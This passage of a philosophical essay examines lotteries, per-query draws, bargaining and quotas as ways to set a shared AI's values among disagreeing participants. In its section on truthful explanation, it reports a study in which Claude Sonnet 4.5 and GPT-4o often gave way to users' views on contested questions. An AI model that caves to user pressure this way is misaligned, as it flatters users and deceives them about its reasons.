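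*Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) extends the idea from elections to group decisions in general. Saunders calls a group democratic if its decisions respond appropriately to its members' expressed wishes, and politically equal if each member has equal influence or an equal chance of it. Drawing a ballot at random meets both conditions, so neither requires majority rule. Majority rule can even conflict with them. If five of nine voters always vote together, the other four never affect the result, and asking them to accept it is like asking them to settle a dispute with a biased coin.

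Saunders does not think that everyone should be equally satisfied. In one of his examples, three quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency and one quarter would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. Over four decisions, majority rule gives the larger group all four. Tossing a coin each time gives the smaller group two on average, which is too many for a quarter of the population, while drawing a ballot at random each time gives it one on average.

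He recommends the method only where a lasting minority would otherwise have no influence. If majorities form differently on each issue, most people win more often than they lose under majority rule, and a lottery would only satisfy fewer of them. In the example with camps of 60, 30 and 10, the camps stay the same on every contested query, so his condition holds. Real participants might divide differently from one issue to the next, with someone siding with the majority on medical privacy and with a minority on how bluntly to criticise a manuscript. The designer can look for such patterns in the reports before deciding whether a lottery is necessary.

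Saunders also thinks the method suits small stakes and groups whose members trust each other, such as friends choosing a restaurant. Permanent control of a shared AI involves much higher stakes and much less trust.

### One winner and no next vote

Amar had a legislature in mind, where many draws take place at once and again every few years. He calculated that a party with 5 percent of the vote in each of 100 districts would have about a 90 percent chance of winning between two and eight seats. Its chance of winning none would be below 0.6 percent, and its chance of winning none twice in a row about 1 in 28,000. The c camp has twice that support, but the single draw gives it a 90 percent chance of permanently getting nothing.

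He rejected the method for choosing a governor. If 2 percent of people vote for eccentrics, a legislature of fifty will have about one eccentric member, who can do little harm, whereas an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. An AI that permanently follows one participant is more like the governor than the legislator, except that its term has no end.

Some of the benefits that Amar and Saunders expect also depend on repetition. Amar argues that a majority that might lose the next election has a reason to treat the minority well. Saunders argues that a minority that has lost every vote so far still has a real chance in the next one, and that every group has a reason to keep persuading others because each convert improves its odds. After a single draw, there is no next vote to win or lose, and persuading others no longer improves a group's odds. Even camp "a", which is the majority,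 has a 40 percent chance of being permanently excluded.

Saunders and Amar both suggest thresholds to keep out unwelcome winners. Saunders considers a threshold of 10 percent to exclude options that only a few people support. Amar would ignore candidates with less than about 1 percent of the vote, mainly to stop people from voting for themselves. Participants in an AI lottery in effect vote for themselves by reporting their own values, so a designer who wanted a threshold would first have to group similar reports.

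A threshold gives people a reason to lie. Suppose 60 people favor a, 31 favor b and 9 favor c, and the designer discards the ballots for c because they fall below the threshold. A c supporter who prefers b to a can raise b's chance from 31/91 to 32/92 by naming b instead. A list of forbidden acts fixed in advance doesn't have this effect.

### Why not toss a coin?

Equal chances may also not be enough to justify a result. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund points out that nothing is fairer than tossing a coin between two options, yet he assumes that a political decision made this way would give nobody a strong moral reason to obey. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) asks why a country that cares only about fairness shouldn't replace its elections with coin tosses, which would cost less and leave everyone equally unable to change the result.

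His explanation is that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent, so a procedure that uses them should do better than chance. He calls a state's commands legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. For democratic decisions, he requires a fair procedure that beats chance and is the best available at finding right answers. Every reasonable citizen must be able to accept the case for it. Objections from people who simply want to dominate others don't count.

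Estlund himself distinguishes random dictatorship, which he calls "Queen for a Day", from a coin toss, because letting a randomly chosen citizen decide favours popular options. Saunders adds that whichever ballot is drawn, someone had a reason for choosing the option on it. But for Estlund, doing better than chance is not enough if another procedure does better still.

Suppose 101 participants judge which of two responses to a query is right, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of being correct. A participant drawn at random is right 60 percent of the time, while the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each participant were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 percent of the time, so the theorem supports majority rule only when people tend to be right. Real judgments are also not independent.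 Estlund titled one chapter of his book "The Irrelevance of the Jury Theorem".

Saunders replies that many political choices have no single best answer. If a society can divide five units of welfare between two equal groups either 3–2 or 2–3, each group can reasonably want the larger share, and the most anyone can ask for is a fair way to decide. Estlund's objection is therefore strongest for contested queries that depend on facts, such as whether a herbal remedy is safe, and weakest for those where people want different things. A designer has good reason to settle factual disputes with evidence and use the lottery only for the rest, though many queries, such as how to describe a small medical risk, involve both facts and preferences.

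The losers of a single draw can still ask the winner what Estlund asks of experts who claim a right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The winner can reply only that she won. That may be enough for one decision, but Estlund also notes that nobody thinks the fair way to distribute a good is to give all of it to the winner of a coin toss.

How much justification the designer owes people depends on what the AI does to them. Estlund writes about states, which can jail people who disobey. Users don't have to take a chatbot's unwelcome advice, and they may be able to switch to another chatbot. If a government agency uses the same AI to decide benefit claims, the claimants have no such choice, and "you had a fair chance to set its values" is a much weaker justification.

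### People who never had a chance

The argument from equal chances gives people who arrive after the draw no reason to accept the result, because they had no chance of winning. If newcomers replace 2 percent of an AI's users each year, about half of its users after 35 years will be people who weren't in the draw.

A defender of the single draw can point out that constitutions also bind people who never voted on them. But people can amend a constitution, and most of its provisions set out how to make later decisions, whereas the single draw settles the contested queries themselves. Even the winner may regret the draw, because the AI will keep following her old values if she changes her mind ten years later.

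LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that no technical design can settle whose interests an AI serves. Institutions have to keep managing that question, and the affected communities need ways to contest and change decisions. A single draw rules this out. Amar thought it foolish even to forbid a second vote on a rejected bill, because circumstances can change suddenly.

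Institutions that have chosen decision makers by lot usually limit what the winners can do and for how long. A one-shot lottery differs more from that practice than per-query randomization does.

| Use of chance | Who gets the power | For how long | What losers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury service | A panel of citizens | One case | Often appeal |
| Amar's lottery voting | One legislator per district | One term | Win over more voters before the next draw |
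| Single draw | One participant | Permanently | Nothing |
| Per-query draw | One participant | One response | Ask again, unless they have already acted on it |

Voters can remove a government, which makes it at least minimally responsive to them, though elections are an imperfect remedy for bad decisions. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, Zakaras repeats the observation that governments make thousands of decisions while citizens have only one vote to control them. Officials chosen purely by lot don't face voters again, so people depend on fixed terms and on successors who can reverse bad decisions, but a single draw for an AI's values provides neither.

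### Treating like cases differently

The per-query draw avoids permanent losers, but two people who ask the same thing may get opposite responses. Amar saw a similar problem with randomly chosen juries. A jury usually hears one case and gives no reasons, so random selection makes inconsistent verdicts more likely, and he thought such inconsistency was in tension with the rule of law. He also opposed drawing ballots to decide individual bills, because the losers could bring the same proposal back the next day.

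In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic account of what is wrong with such inconsistency. He imagined a parliament divided over abortion that compromises by making it a crime only for women born in even-numbered years. Most people reject what he called checkerboard laws, but it is hard to say why. Fairness, by which Dworkin meant the right division of political power, seems to favour the compromise, since each body of opinion gets a share of the law. Justice doesn't clearly forbid it either, because someone who thinks the ban unjust should prefer that it apply to half of all women rather than all.

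Dworkin concluded that people also care about what he called integrity, the ideal that a government should act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone. The parliament in his example relies on a principle to justify half of its law but has to reject the same principle to justify the other half.

This does not obviously apply to random treatment. Suppose a public health service uses the AI with 100 participants to decide what happens when a 16-year-old asks for treatment in confidence. The a camp would keep it private, the b camp would tell her parents and the c camp would tell a social worker. Under the per-query draw, about 60 of every 100 such patients keep their privacy. A defender can say that the service treats patients alike because it gives them all the same odds, whereas Dworkin's parliament singled out a class of women.

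The difference is smaller than it looks. Nobody chooses her year of birth, and if the parliament had tossed a coin between odd and even years, every woman would have had the same chance of escaping the ban, but the law would hardly be more acceptable. Nobody could give a woman born in an even year a principle that made her a criminal but not her neighbour, and the same is true of the girl whose parents now know about her treatment.

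Dworkin accepted some uses of chance, such as letting luck decide which of a tyrant's prisoners we rescue when we can't rescue them all. The same principle, that everyone has a claim to rescue, applies to every prisoner, but rescue is scarce. The health service, however, could keep every patient's secret or none. The designer might answer that control over the AI is scarce and that the lottery shares it out fairly. But that treats the principles a community lives by as a good to divide among its members, which Dworkin opposed.

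Saunders replies that integrity matters for questions of principle and not for ordinary policy. The objection therefore leaves a designer free to randomise how frank an AI should be about somebody's novel. He also points out that majority rule doesn't guarantee consistency either, as in the case of the three judges and the contract. He accepts some loss of coherence as a consequence of sharing power.

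The point about majorities answers only part of the objection. Majorities can adopt positions that don't fit together, but Dworkin objected to treating people in the same situation differently. A majority's rule on medical privacy, however foolish, would at least apply to every patient.

A better reply is that an AI need not act for a community. Dworkin demanded integrity from governments, which use force in everybody's name. Nobody thinks a newspaper is unprincipled because its letters page prints opposing views. The per-query draw is more like the letters page when the AI only offers advice and makes clear that other participants would advise differently, but more like the checkerboard law when the AI decides on behalf of a public body. The single draw treats every patient alike, but it doesn't fully satisfy Dworkin either, because its principles belong to one person and Dworkin wanted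 principles that a community could regard as its own.

### When one rule shuts the same people out

Consistency also has a drawback missing from Dworkin's example. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not necessarily a serious wrong, because the applicant can try elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, its arbitrary features can shut the same person out of a whole field of work. They suggest adding randomness to such decisions so that the same person is not rejected everywhere.

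Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants and always gives the same applicant the same result. If ten employers use it, one in five qualified applicants who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If the employers instead made independent errors at the same rate, about one in 10 million would be rejected by all ten.

Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson develop the argument in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). A model's predictions are uncertain, and a person who falls just short of the cut-off may have nearly as good a claim as one who passes. Always giving the resource to the person with the higher score ignores this uncertainty and the strength of the other person's claim, while a lottery can give both people a chance.

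Values can exclude people in the same way errors can. Suppose 30 charitable foundations use one AI to choose which projects to fund, and a researcher's project appeals only to the c camp's values. Under the single draw, there is a 90 percent chance that all 30 will reject her. With an independent draw for each application, the chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. This is a better argument for the per-query draw than any based on the long-run mixture, because it concerns what happens to a particular person.

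Randomness doesn't help someone whose values no participant shares, since they still have no chance with any of the foundations. It is also desirable only when a rejection reflects a mistake or a reasonable disagreement, because a dangerous project that 30 foundations should refuse would also get 30 chances. In cases like the 16-year-old's, a single disclosure does the harm, so fair treatment by the next clinic comes too late.

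### What an AI can truthfully tell the user

People who lose a decision usually want to know why. Under the single draw, the designer can publish one explanation, that the AI follows a particular set of values because a lottery selected them. The AI can then defend its responses with reasons based on those values, which stay the same from one user to the next.

Under the per-query draw, if the lottery picks a member of the b camp, the AI can explain response b with reasons that follow from that person's values. These may be good reasons, but on their own they mislead the user, because someone who asks the same question a minute later may get response a with equally confident reasons. A truthful explanation also has to say that participants disagree about the question, that a lottery chose whose values the response follows, that 30 percent of participants hold those values, and that most of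 the others would have answered differently.

Disclosure changes how people use the response. A user who learns that it had a 30 percent chance of being selected may ask again until she gets the one she wants, or give it less weight. Some participants may object to disclosure, since their share of responses is worth less if each one comes with a warning. But the alternative is to let users believe that the AI would tell everyone the same thing. When the response is a decision rather than advice, hiding the draw would also deprive people of the information they need to challenge the decision.

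*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) explains why a good mixture of views across users doesn't guarantee that any one user meets a variety of them. Training on human ratings tends to make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A sycophantic model can express every view in the population but express each one only to people who already hold it.

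Suppose 600 users belong to camp a, 300 to camp b and 100 to camp c. A fully sycophantic AI gives 600 a responses, 300 b responses and 100 c responses. The per-query draw gives the same totals on average, so someone who checks only the totals can't tell the two apart. But under the draw, only 46 percent of users hear their own camp's view, compared with all of them under sycophancy.

The per-query draw therefore exposes users to disagreement without showing them that people disagree. A user who prefers response a but gets b sees one confident response and may not realise that most participants share her view. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend three practices that would help. In scoping, a model marks a view as partial. In signalling, it points out a conflict of values instead of downplaying it. In repair, it changes its position only for reasons such as new evidence or a value the user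 hadn't considered, and never because the user is insistent or annoyed.

Drawing afresh on every message causes particular trouble when a user objects to a response and asks again. Suppose she first received response b. The new draw will select a different response with probability 0.7. If it does, she will probably think that her objection persuaded the AI, or that it gave in, when neither is true. The AI could avoid this by keeping one draw for the whole conversation, or by telling her that a new draw produced the change.

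Models may also fail to hold a drawn position under pressure. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100. On prompts about contested values, both models often shifted towards agreement with the user, and their revisions scored poorly on whether they were based on reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a small-scale illustration, both models are now old, and somebody has to decide what counts as a principled revision. But if newer models behave similarly, a user could talk the AI out of the c camp's values within a few messages, even after the lottery selected them. Sycophancy would undermine the single draw in the same way.

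### What people think of decisions by lot

Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen's *Decisions by Coin Toss* (2010) reports several experiments in which people strongly opposed tossing a coin even when they agreed that no argument favoured either option. They objected most in matters of life and death, even when they thought everyone involved should have the same chance of being saved. They disliked tossing an actual coin more than the abstract idea of choosing at random. They were more willing to accept a random choice when the decision maker might otherwise favour somebody.

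These results suggest that people can find a lottery fair and still think it the wrong way to decide. They also suggest that a designer might defend a lottery as protection against her own bias. That defence suits the single draw at least as well as the per-query draw, since whoever chose an AI's permanent values by hand would have great power. People will probably resist the per-query draw most on medical and other grave queries, where it would look like a coin toss over somebody's life. The experiments did not test either kind of lottery in an AI, so both predictions are tentative.

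Surveys on how to choose an AI's values give only indirect evidence. One survey, designed before the release of ChatGPT, asked 1,000 people in the United States about a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker, all much more capable than the AI systems of the time. Respondents gave low ratings to letting the company decide what the AI should do, especially when asked whether they would trust the result. Following the user's own values scored well for the assistant and the robot but worse for the government adviser. Across the three cases, respondents gave the highest ratings to an AI that considers many possible outcomes and chooses the one it believes is best for society.

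None of the options was a lottery. The low rating for companies may mean that people dislike control by any single party, which would count against the single draw, or only that they distrust companies. The high rating for the best outcome for society is also easy to misread, because the option doesn't specify whose idea of "best" the AI would use. People from all three camps could support it while expecting different responses.

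Amar ended his proposal by asking whether modern Americans, few of whom share the ancient Greeks' view of fate, could accept such a visible use of chance. The designer of an AI will not settle this by asking participants before the draw. Andreoni and colleagues found in their experiment that people often choose equal chances at the start and want something else once they know more about who will win. The designer would have to ask the same people again after telling them they had lost.

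## Looking for a compromise that everyone prefers to the lottery

A lottery over the camps' first choices can leave out a response that every camp prefers to the lottery. Suppose the AI with 100 participants has a fourth possible response, d, on every contested query. Each participant values her own camp's response at 1, d at 0.8 and the other two at 0. For example, when the 16-year-old asks for treatment in confidence, d might be to keep the visit private and offer to help her tell a parent or a social worker.

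| Camp | Lottery | Always a | Always d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (60 people) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| b (30 people) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| c (10 people) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total for all 100 | 46 | 60 | 80 |

Everyone expects more from d than from the lottery, but random dictatorship never selects d because it is nobody's first choice. The expected loss is the same under the single draw and the per-query draw, but the two differ in when people could still agree to avoid it. With a single draw, the participants have to agree beforehand, because afterward the winning camp gets 1 on every query and has no reason to accept d. Under the per-query draw, all three camps would still gain by switching to d later, because even the a camp averages only about 0.6 over many queries.

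The largest camp is the hardest to persuade. If d were worth only 0.5 to everyone, the b and c camps would still prefer it to the lottery, but the a camp would not.

### Bargaining with a draw as the fallback

Participants who know these numbers have a reason to negotiate. Economists call the result of failed negotiations the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is a majority vote, the a camp can refuse every offer and get its way. If it is a lottery, the a camp has a 40 percent chance of getting nothing, so it too can gain from a deal.

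Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed a procedure of this kind for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. Without the negotiations, this procedure would be random dictatorship.

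In their example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She gives 40 percent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and recommends pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She gives 30 percent to a theory that counts the welfare of pigs but not of clams and recommends linguine with clams, and 10 percent to a theory that counts all animals and recommends lentil curry. She gives the remaining 20 percent to a theory that forbids pork and allows either of the other dishes. If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible.

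Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. Sixty of its 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. The example doesn't specify how much each theory objects to each dish, so this is a judgment about how the negotiations would go rather than a calculation.

### Whether anyone has to hold the draw

If all 100 participants vote for d, it is certain to win. But if negotiations fail, the lottery might select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This works because the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that delegates in a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time.

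The participants in choosing an AI's values are real people, so the designer has to be willing to hold the lottery and follow its result. If members of the largest camp know that the option with the most votes will win, they have no reason to bargain.

The agreement also has to be binding. Suppose all 100 participants have promised to vote for d. Someone who breaks the promise and votes for her favourite raises her expected value from 0.8 to 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.8 = 0.802. Everyone has the same incentive, and if they all break the promise, they are back to the original lottery. Under random dictatorship, no one can do better than naming their favourite, whatever others do, so nobody has an incentive to name a compromise.

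The designer could instead ask each participant to name a favourite and say whether she accepts d, then use d only if everyone accepts it and otherwise hold the draw. A participant who refuses would trigger the lottery, which is worse for her than d. But one stubborn or confused person could block the compromise for the other 99. Requiring only 95 acceptances would prevent this, at the risk of imposing d on up to five people who prefer the lottery.

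### Choosing between compromises

There may be several compromises that everyone prefers to the lottery, each better for some camps than for others. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, choose between them with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. For two parties, it selects the option x that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

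(u₁(x) − u₁(disagreement)) · (u₂(x) − u₂(disagreement)).

They too write about one person torn between moral theories. If she is dividing something like a charity budget, each theory starts with a share of the money equal to her credence in it. If she must choose a single act, each theory instead gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals her credence in that theory. The winning theory decides, and the theories can make contracts before the draw.

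In their example, a mine is flooding with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Someone can block either shaft, which saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, or block neither, in which case six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She is equally torn between a theory that values the two kinds of animal equally and one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the giraffes is worth 10 according to both theories, and saving the canaries is worth 20 and 5. A coin toss between these is therefore worth 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both theories prefer it to the toss, and it is the Nash solution. (The paper's own table gives 16 and 8, which don't match the number of survivors but lead to the same result.)

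If the 100 participants bargain as individuals, the Nash rule selects d on about 99.6 percent of contested queries and a on the rest. That small share is a concession to a's supporters, who have the least to gain from a deal.

The rule doesn't help when there are only two possible responses. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves points out that it then always recommends the lottery, because moving the odds towards one side's favourite makes the other side worse off. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply their theory to someone who could save two people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. If she has 10 percent credence in a moral theory on which she should push him and 90 percent in one on which she must not, no deal is possible and she pushes him with probability 0.1. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

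They also offer a version without randomness. When bargaining leaves the result to chance, the person does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. For the shared AI, this would let the a camp decide every query on which the camps can't agree. It would also weaken the a camp's reason to compromise on the others, since its members would know they get their way whenever negotiations fail.

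### How much to settle in one bargain

People can often reach a better deal by negotiating several questions at once. Greaves gives an example with two choices and two equally likely moral theories. The first choice is whether to kill one person or let two die, and the second is whether to spend money on helping the local needy or on reducing the risk of human extinction. Under a utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. Under a common-sense theory, not killing is much better and helping the local needy is slightly better.

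| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Kill one, help the local needy | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Let two die, help the local needy | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they have only two options each time, so they end up with two coin tosses and each theory has an expected value of 0. If they bargain over both choices together, each theory can concede the choice it cares less about, and both get 9.

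Participants' gains from negotiating depend on how many topics they negotiate over together. They can negotiate over all the AI's behaviour at once even if the fallback is a per-query draw. The benefit of negotiating over many topics together is therefore not a reason to choose the single draw, even though that draw also covers everything at once.

Newberry and Ord note that broader decisions leave more room for compromise and less risk of inconsistency, but make it harder to work out what the parliament would agree on. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a decision should cover whatever plans a person can decide on at the time, which usually excludes a plan for the rest of her life. By that standard, participants could bargain over a list of topics such as medical privacy and frank criticism, but not over every query the AI will ever receive.

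### Setting floors at the lottery's value

The designer can also calculate a compromise from people's reports instead of asking them to negotiate. Wojtowicz and colleagues define harm-bounded alignment as the impact ψ that solves

maximise Σ wₙ (θₙ · ψ), subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every participant n.

Here wₙ is the weight the designer gives participant n's welfare, and bₙ is the least welfare she may receive, called her floor. One floor they suggest is the welfare she would expect from a random dictatorship whose probabilities equal the welfare weights. The problem then always has a solution, because the lottery's expected impact meets every floor. Like their other floors, this one amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. In Corollary 2, participant n's weight becomes wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ is zero for anyone who ends up above her floor.

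For Ana, Ben and Carl from the earlier example, only the lottery's impact meets all of these floors. Any change in how often the AI is frank or gives warnings would make at least one of them worse off.

Two other participants, Eva and Dan, have more to trade. They face the same queries about the manuscript and the herbal remedy, and their welfare counts equally. Eva's weights on frankness and caution are (4, 1) and Dan's are (−3, −2). They disagree on both queries, but frankness matters four times as much as caution to Eva and only one and a half times as much to Dan.

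| Method | Frank | Warns | Eva's welfare | Dan's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with equal chances | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total | 100% | 0% | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Highest total with lottery floors | 83% | 0% | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nash bargaining | 73% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.46 |

The highest total comes from an AI that is always frank and never gives warnings, but this leaves Dan worse off than the lottery. With the floors, the AI is frank only five times out of six, which brings Dan up to 0. By the corollary, this solution can also be described as counting Dan's welfare a third more heavily than Eva's.

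The floors guarantee that nobody does worse than under the lottery, but not that everyone does better. Here, Eva gets the entire gain. Nash bargaining divides the gain more evenly, but the total is lower.

### What participants gain by lying

Both methods use how strongly people feel about each feature, so people can gain by misreporting it. Suppose Dan claims weights of (−3, −1), understating how much he dislikes warnings. An AI without warnings now looks like a smaller benefit to him. Under the rule with floors, the AI therefore has to be gentler to keep him at his floor, and it is frank 67 percent of the time. Dan's real welfare rises from 0 to 1, while Eva's falls from 1.67 to 0.33. The same lie raises his welfare from 0.63 to 1.13 under Nash bargaining, but would have no effect under random dictatorship.

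Eva can lie too. If she claims weights of (3, 1), exaggerating how much warnings matter to her relative to frankness, the two reports become exact opposites. No arrangement then appears better than the lottery for both of them, and if the AI falls back on the lottery, both get 0. So they can lose the compromise when both lie, even though either lie alone would have helped the person telling it.

Newberry and Ord can assume that their imaginary delegates are honest, but the designer of an AI can't make that assumption. Gibbard's work suggests that no rule will remove the problem entirely, since random dictatorship is strategyproof partly because it ignores compromises like d.

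### When someone wants to harm the others

Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a lottery fallback can also give extra power to people who want to hurt others. The essay is about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an extremely powerful AI that would do what humanity as a whole wants. Everyone alive would have a delegate, and the delegates would negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote.

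Cederborg imagines a man called Bill who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. Because Bill's vote might win, the other delegates have to offer him something to vote differently. The more harm he wants to do, the more they will offer, so the greatest advantage goes to whoever wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible.

Suppose 99 of an AI's 100 participants have agreed on a response d, which each values at 0.8, and the last threatens to vote for another response, h. If h is worth 0 to the others, each of them expects 0.99 · 0.8 = 0.792 from the lottery, so each will give up at most 0.008 for his agreement. If h is worth −100 to them, each expects −0.208 and will give up as much as 1.008. That is 126 times as much, although his chance of winning is 1 percent in both cases.

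The threat may also depend on whether the fallback is a single draw or a per-query draw. If h does all its damage the first time, as publishing patient records would, the AI will almost certainly do that damage eventually under a per-query draw, while under a single draw the probability is only 1 percent. Unless the others fear his permanent control of the AI even more, he can demand much more when the fallback is a per-query draw.

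This seems to conflict with Newberry and Ord's claim that a theory can't gain influence in their parliament merely by treating more decisions as high-stakes. Cederborg explains the difference by pointing out that a person rarely believes in a moral theory whose goal is to hurt her other theories, but in any large population some people will want to hurt others. A procedure that works for one person's moral doubts may therefore be dangerous when the delegates represent people.

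Cederborg considers two fixes and rejects both. The first would allow delegates to vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. In a population of billions, every action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off by their own standards, so no options would be left. The second would remove the lottery, but then a united 51 percent could do anything it liked to the other 49 percent, even if it cared very little about doing so. Cederborg concludes that each person needs real influence over the AI's goals concerning them, which an AI that simply follows the group's wishes can't provide.

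In a comment on the essay, one reader answered that developers would rather align an AI with their own goals than with everyone's. Cederborg replied that building an AI that follows instructions would not stop somebody from later building one that follows a whole population. They were discussing which problem deserves attention first, and the reader did not answer the argument about threats.

The argument is weaker for an AI with a limited job. With 100 participants and a defined set of queries, there may well be responses that everyone prefers to the lottery, as d shows. The designer can also forbid the worst acts before collecting any reports, so nobody can use them as threats. Bill could then demand only the concessions people would make to avoid the worst permitted response. But the designer has to decide what counts as harm, and participants may disagree about that too. The b camp may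 think it harms a 16-year-old to keep her treatment from her parents, while the a camp may think it harms her to tell them.

### Giving several views in one response

If a user asks what the AI thinks about a contested question, the AI can describe the views of the a, b and c camps in one response. This works as a compromise like d if each camp cares mainly about being heard. Each camp's view also reaches more people than under the per-query draw, which gives any one user only a 10 percent chance of seeing the c camp's view.

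The designer still has to decide how much space each view gets. In a 300-word response, proportional shares would give the c camp 30 words, which may be too few to explain its reasons. Equal shares would give it 100, but could make a view held by a tenth of participants look as common as the majority's. Equal shares would also reward people for splitting into more camps, as would a lottery that drew a camp instead of a person.

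Some participants will reject the format itself. Someone who thinks an AI should give a frank opinion of a bad manuscript won't be satisfied with a survey of possible opinions, and someone who considers a view dangerous may not want the AI to present it at all.

Describing several views also can't settle a dispute when the AI has to act. It either tells the girl's parents about her treatment or it doesn't. Asking her to choose would not be neutral, because the b camp thinks her parents should know regardless of what she wants, and doing nothing would give the a camp its preferred result. The AI also can't always act partly on each view. In the trolley case, Kaczmarek and colleagues note that dangling the man's legs over the track would still violate his rights, even though he would survive and one of the two strangers would be saved. In the flooding mine, partly blocking both shafts would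 kill all the animals. If the camps can't agree on a compromise for such a query, the designer still needs a draw, a vote or a fixed rule.

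## Choosing how often to draw

A designer who finds a single draw too risky and a per-query draw too erratic can choose something in between, such as drawing again for each version of the model, each year, each subject, each user or each task. The draw interval is the stretch of behaviour that one draw governs. The c camp can expect 10 percent of contested queries with any interval, as long as its length doesn't depend on who wins. In the model used by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the interval therefore changes neither expected welfare nor strategyproofness. It does affect how much the results vary around the average and which actions follow the same person's values.

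### Intervals between the two extremes

Drawing once per model version suits developers, who already train each version separately. The drawback is that the developer controls the release dates. Suppose a version normally lasts a year, but the developer replaces it after six months if the draw didn't go to the a camp. The a camp then governs 75 percent of the time instead of 60, and the c camp about 6 percent instead of 10. With a fixed term, such as a calendar year, the developer loses this discretion and users know when the AI's values may change.

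With a draw per subject, one person's values might govern medical privacy and another's how frankly the AI criticises manuscripts. The AI then treats all patients alike, which meets most of Dworkin's objection within a subject, though not across subjects. But somebody has to define the subjects. A teenager's request for help hiding an eating disorder from her parents could fall under medical privacy or child safety, and different camps may have won those draws.

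With one draw per user, a single participant's values govern every response to that user's account. If there are 10,000 equally active users, the c camp's overall share of responses will be very close to 10 percent. Yet nine in ten of the users who agree with the c camp will never get its responses unless they open new accounts to get new draws. If a response affects only the user, the designer can let her choose the values instead of using a lottery.

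Drawing once per task or conversation gives linked steps the same result, provided the system can recognise that they are linked. Maya and Leo's flight and hotel would match only if both bookings carried the same task label. An agent that divides a job among several copies of itself would also have to pass the result to each copy.

| Draw interval | What follows one person's values | Who bears the risk of a bad draw | What a user sees |
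|---|---|---|---|
| All time | Everything | The losing camps, permanently | One steady AI |
| Model version | Everything until the next release | The losing camps, until then | Values may change with an update |
| Fixed term | Everything until a known date | The losing camps, for the term | Values may change on that date |
| Subject | All responses on the subject | People who care most about it | The same position as other users get |
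| User | Everything one account asks for | That user | A steady AI that may differ from a friend's |
| Task or conversation | All steps of the task | People the task affects | Values may change with the next task |
| Query | One response | People the response affects | Values may change with every message |

### More draws or fewer interruptions

Suppose the AI's behaviour divides into K intervals of equal importance, each with its own independent draw. A camp that wins each draw with probability p has an expected share of p, and the variance of its share is p(1 − p)/K. Halving the standard deviation requires four times as many draws.

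As with single queries, the variance falls less if some intervals matter much more than others. If the designer draws separately for 20 subjects, but half of all contested queries concern one of them, the c camp's share varies about as much as it would with four equally common subjects.

Drawing less often interrupts fewer linked actions. If projects last a month and terms last a year, about one project in 12 will be under way when a term ends. Two independent draws select different camps 54 percent of the time, so about 4.5 percent of projects will change camps midway. The next table applies both calculations to an AI that serves for ten years.

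| Draw interval | Number of draws | Standard deviation of the c camp's share | One-month projects that change camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1 | 30 points | 0% |
| One year | 10 | 9.5 points | 4.5% |
| Three months | 40 | 4.7 points | 18% |
| One month | 120 | 2.7 points | 54% |

The designer can avoid the interruptions by letting each project finish under the values it started with. This works well for projects that end soon, but it would let a camp extend its influence by starting very long ones.

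### Replacing luck with quotas

With ten one-year terms and an independent draw for each, the c camp gets one term on average, but it has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting none and a 26 percent chance of getting at least two. A fixed quota would give the a camp six terms, the b camp three and the c camp exactly one.

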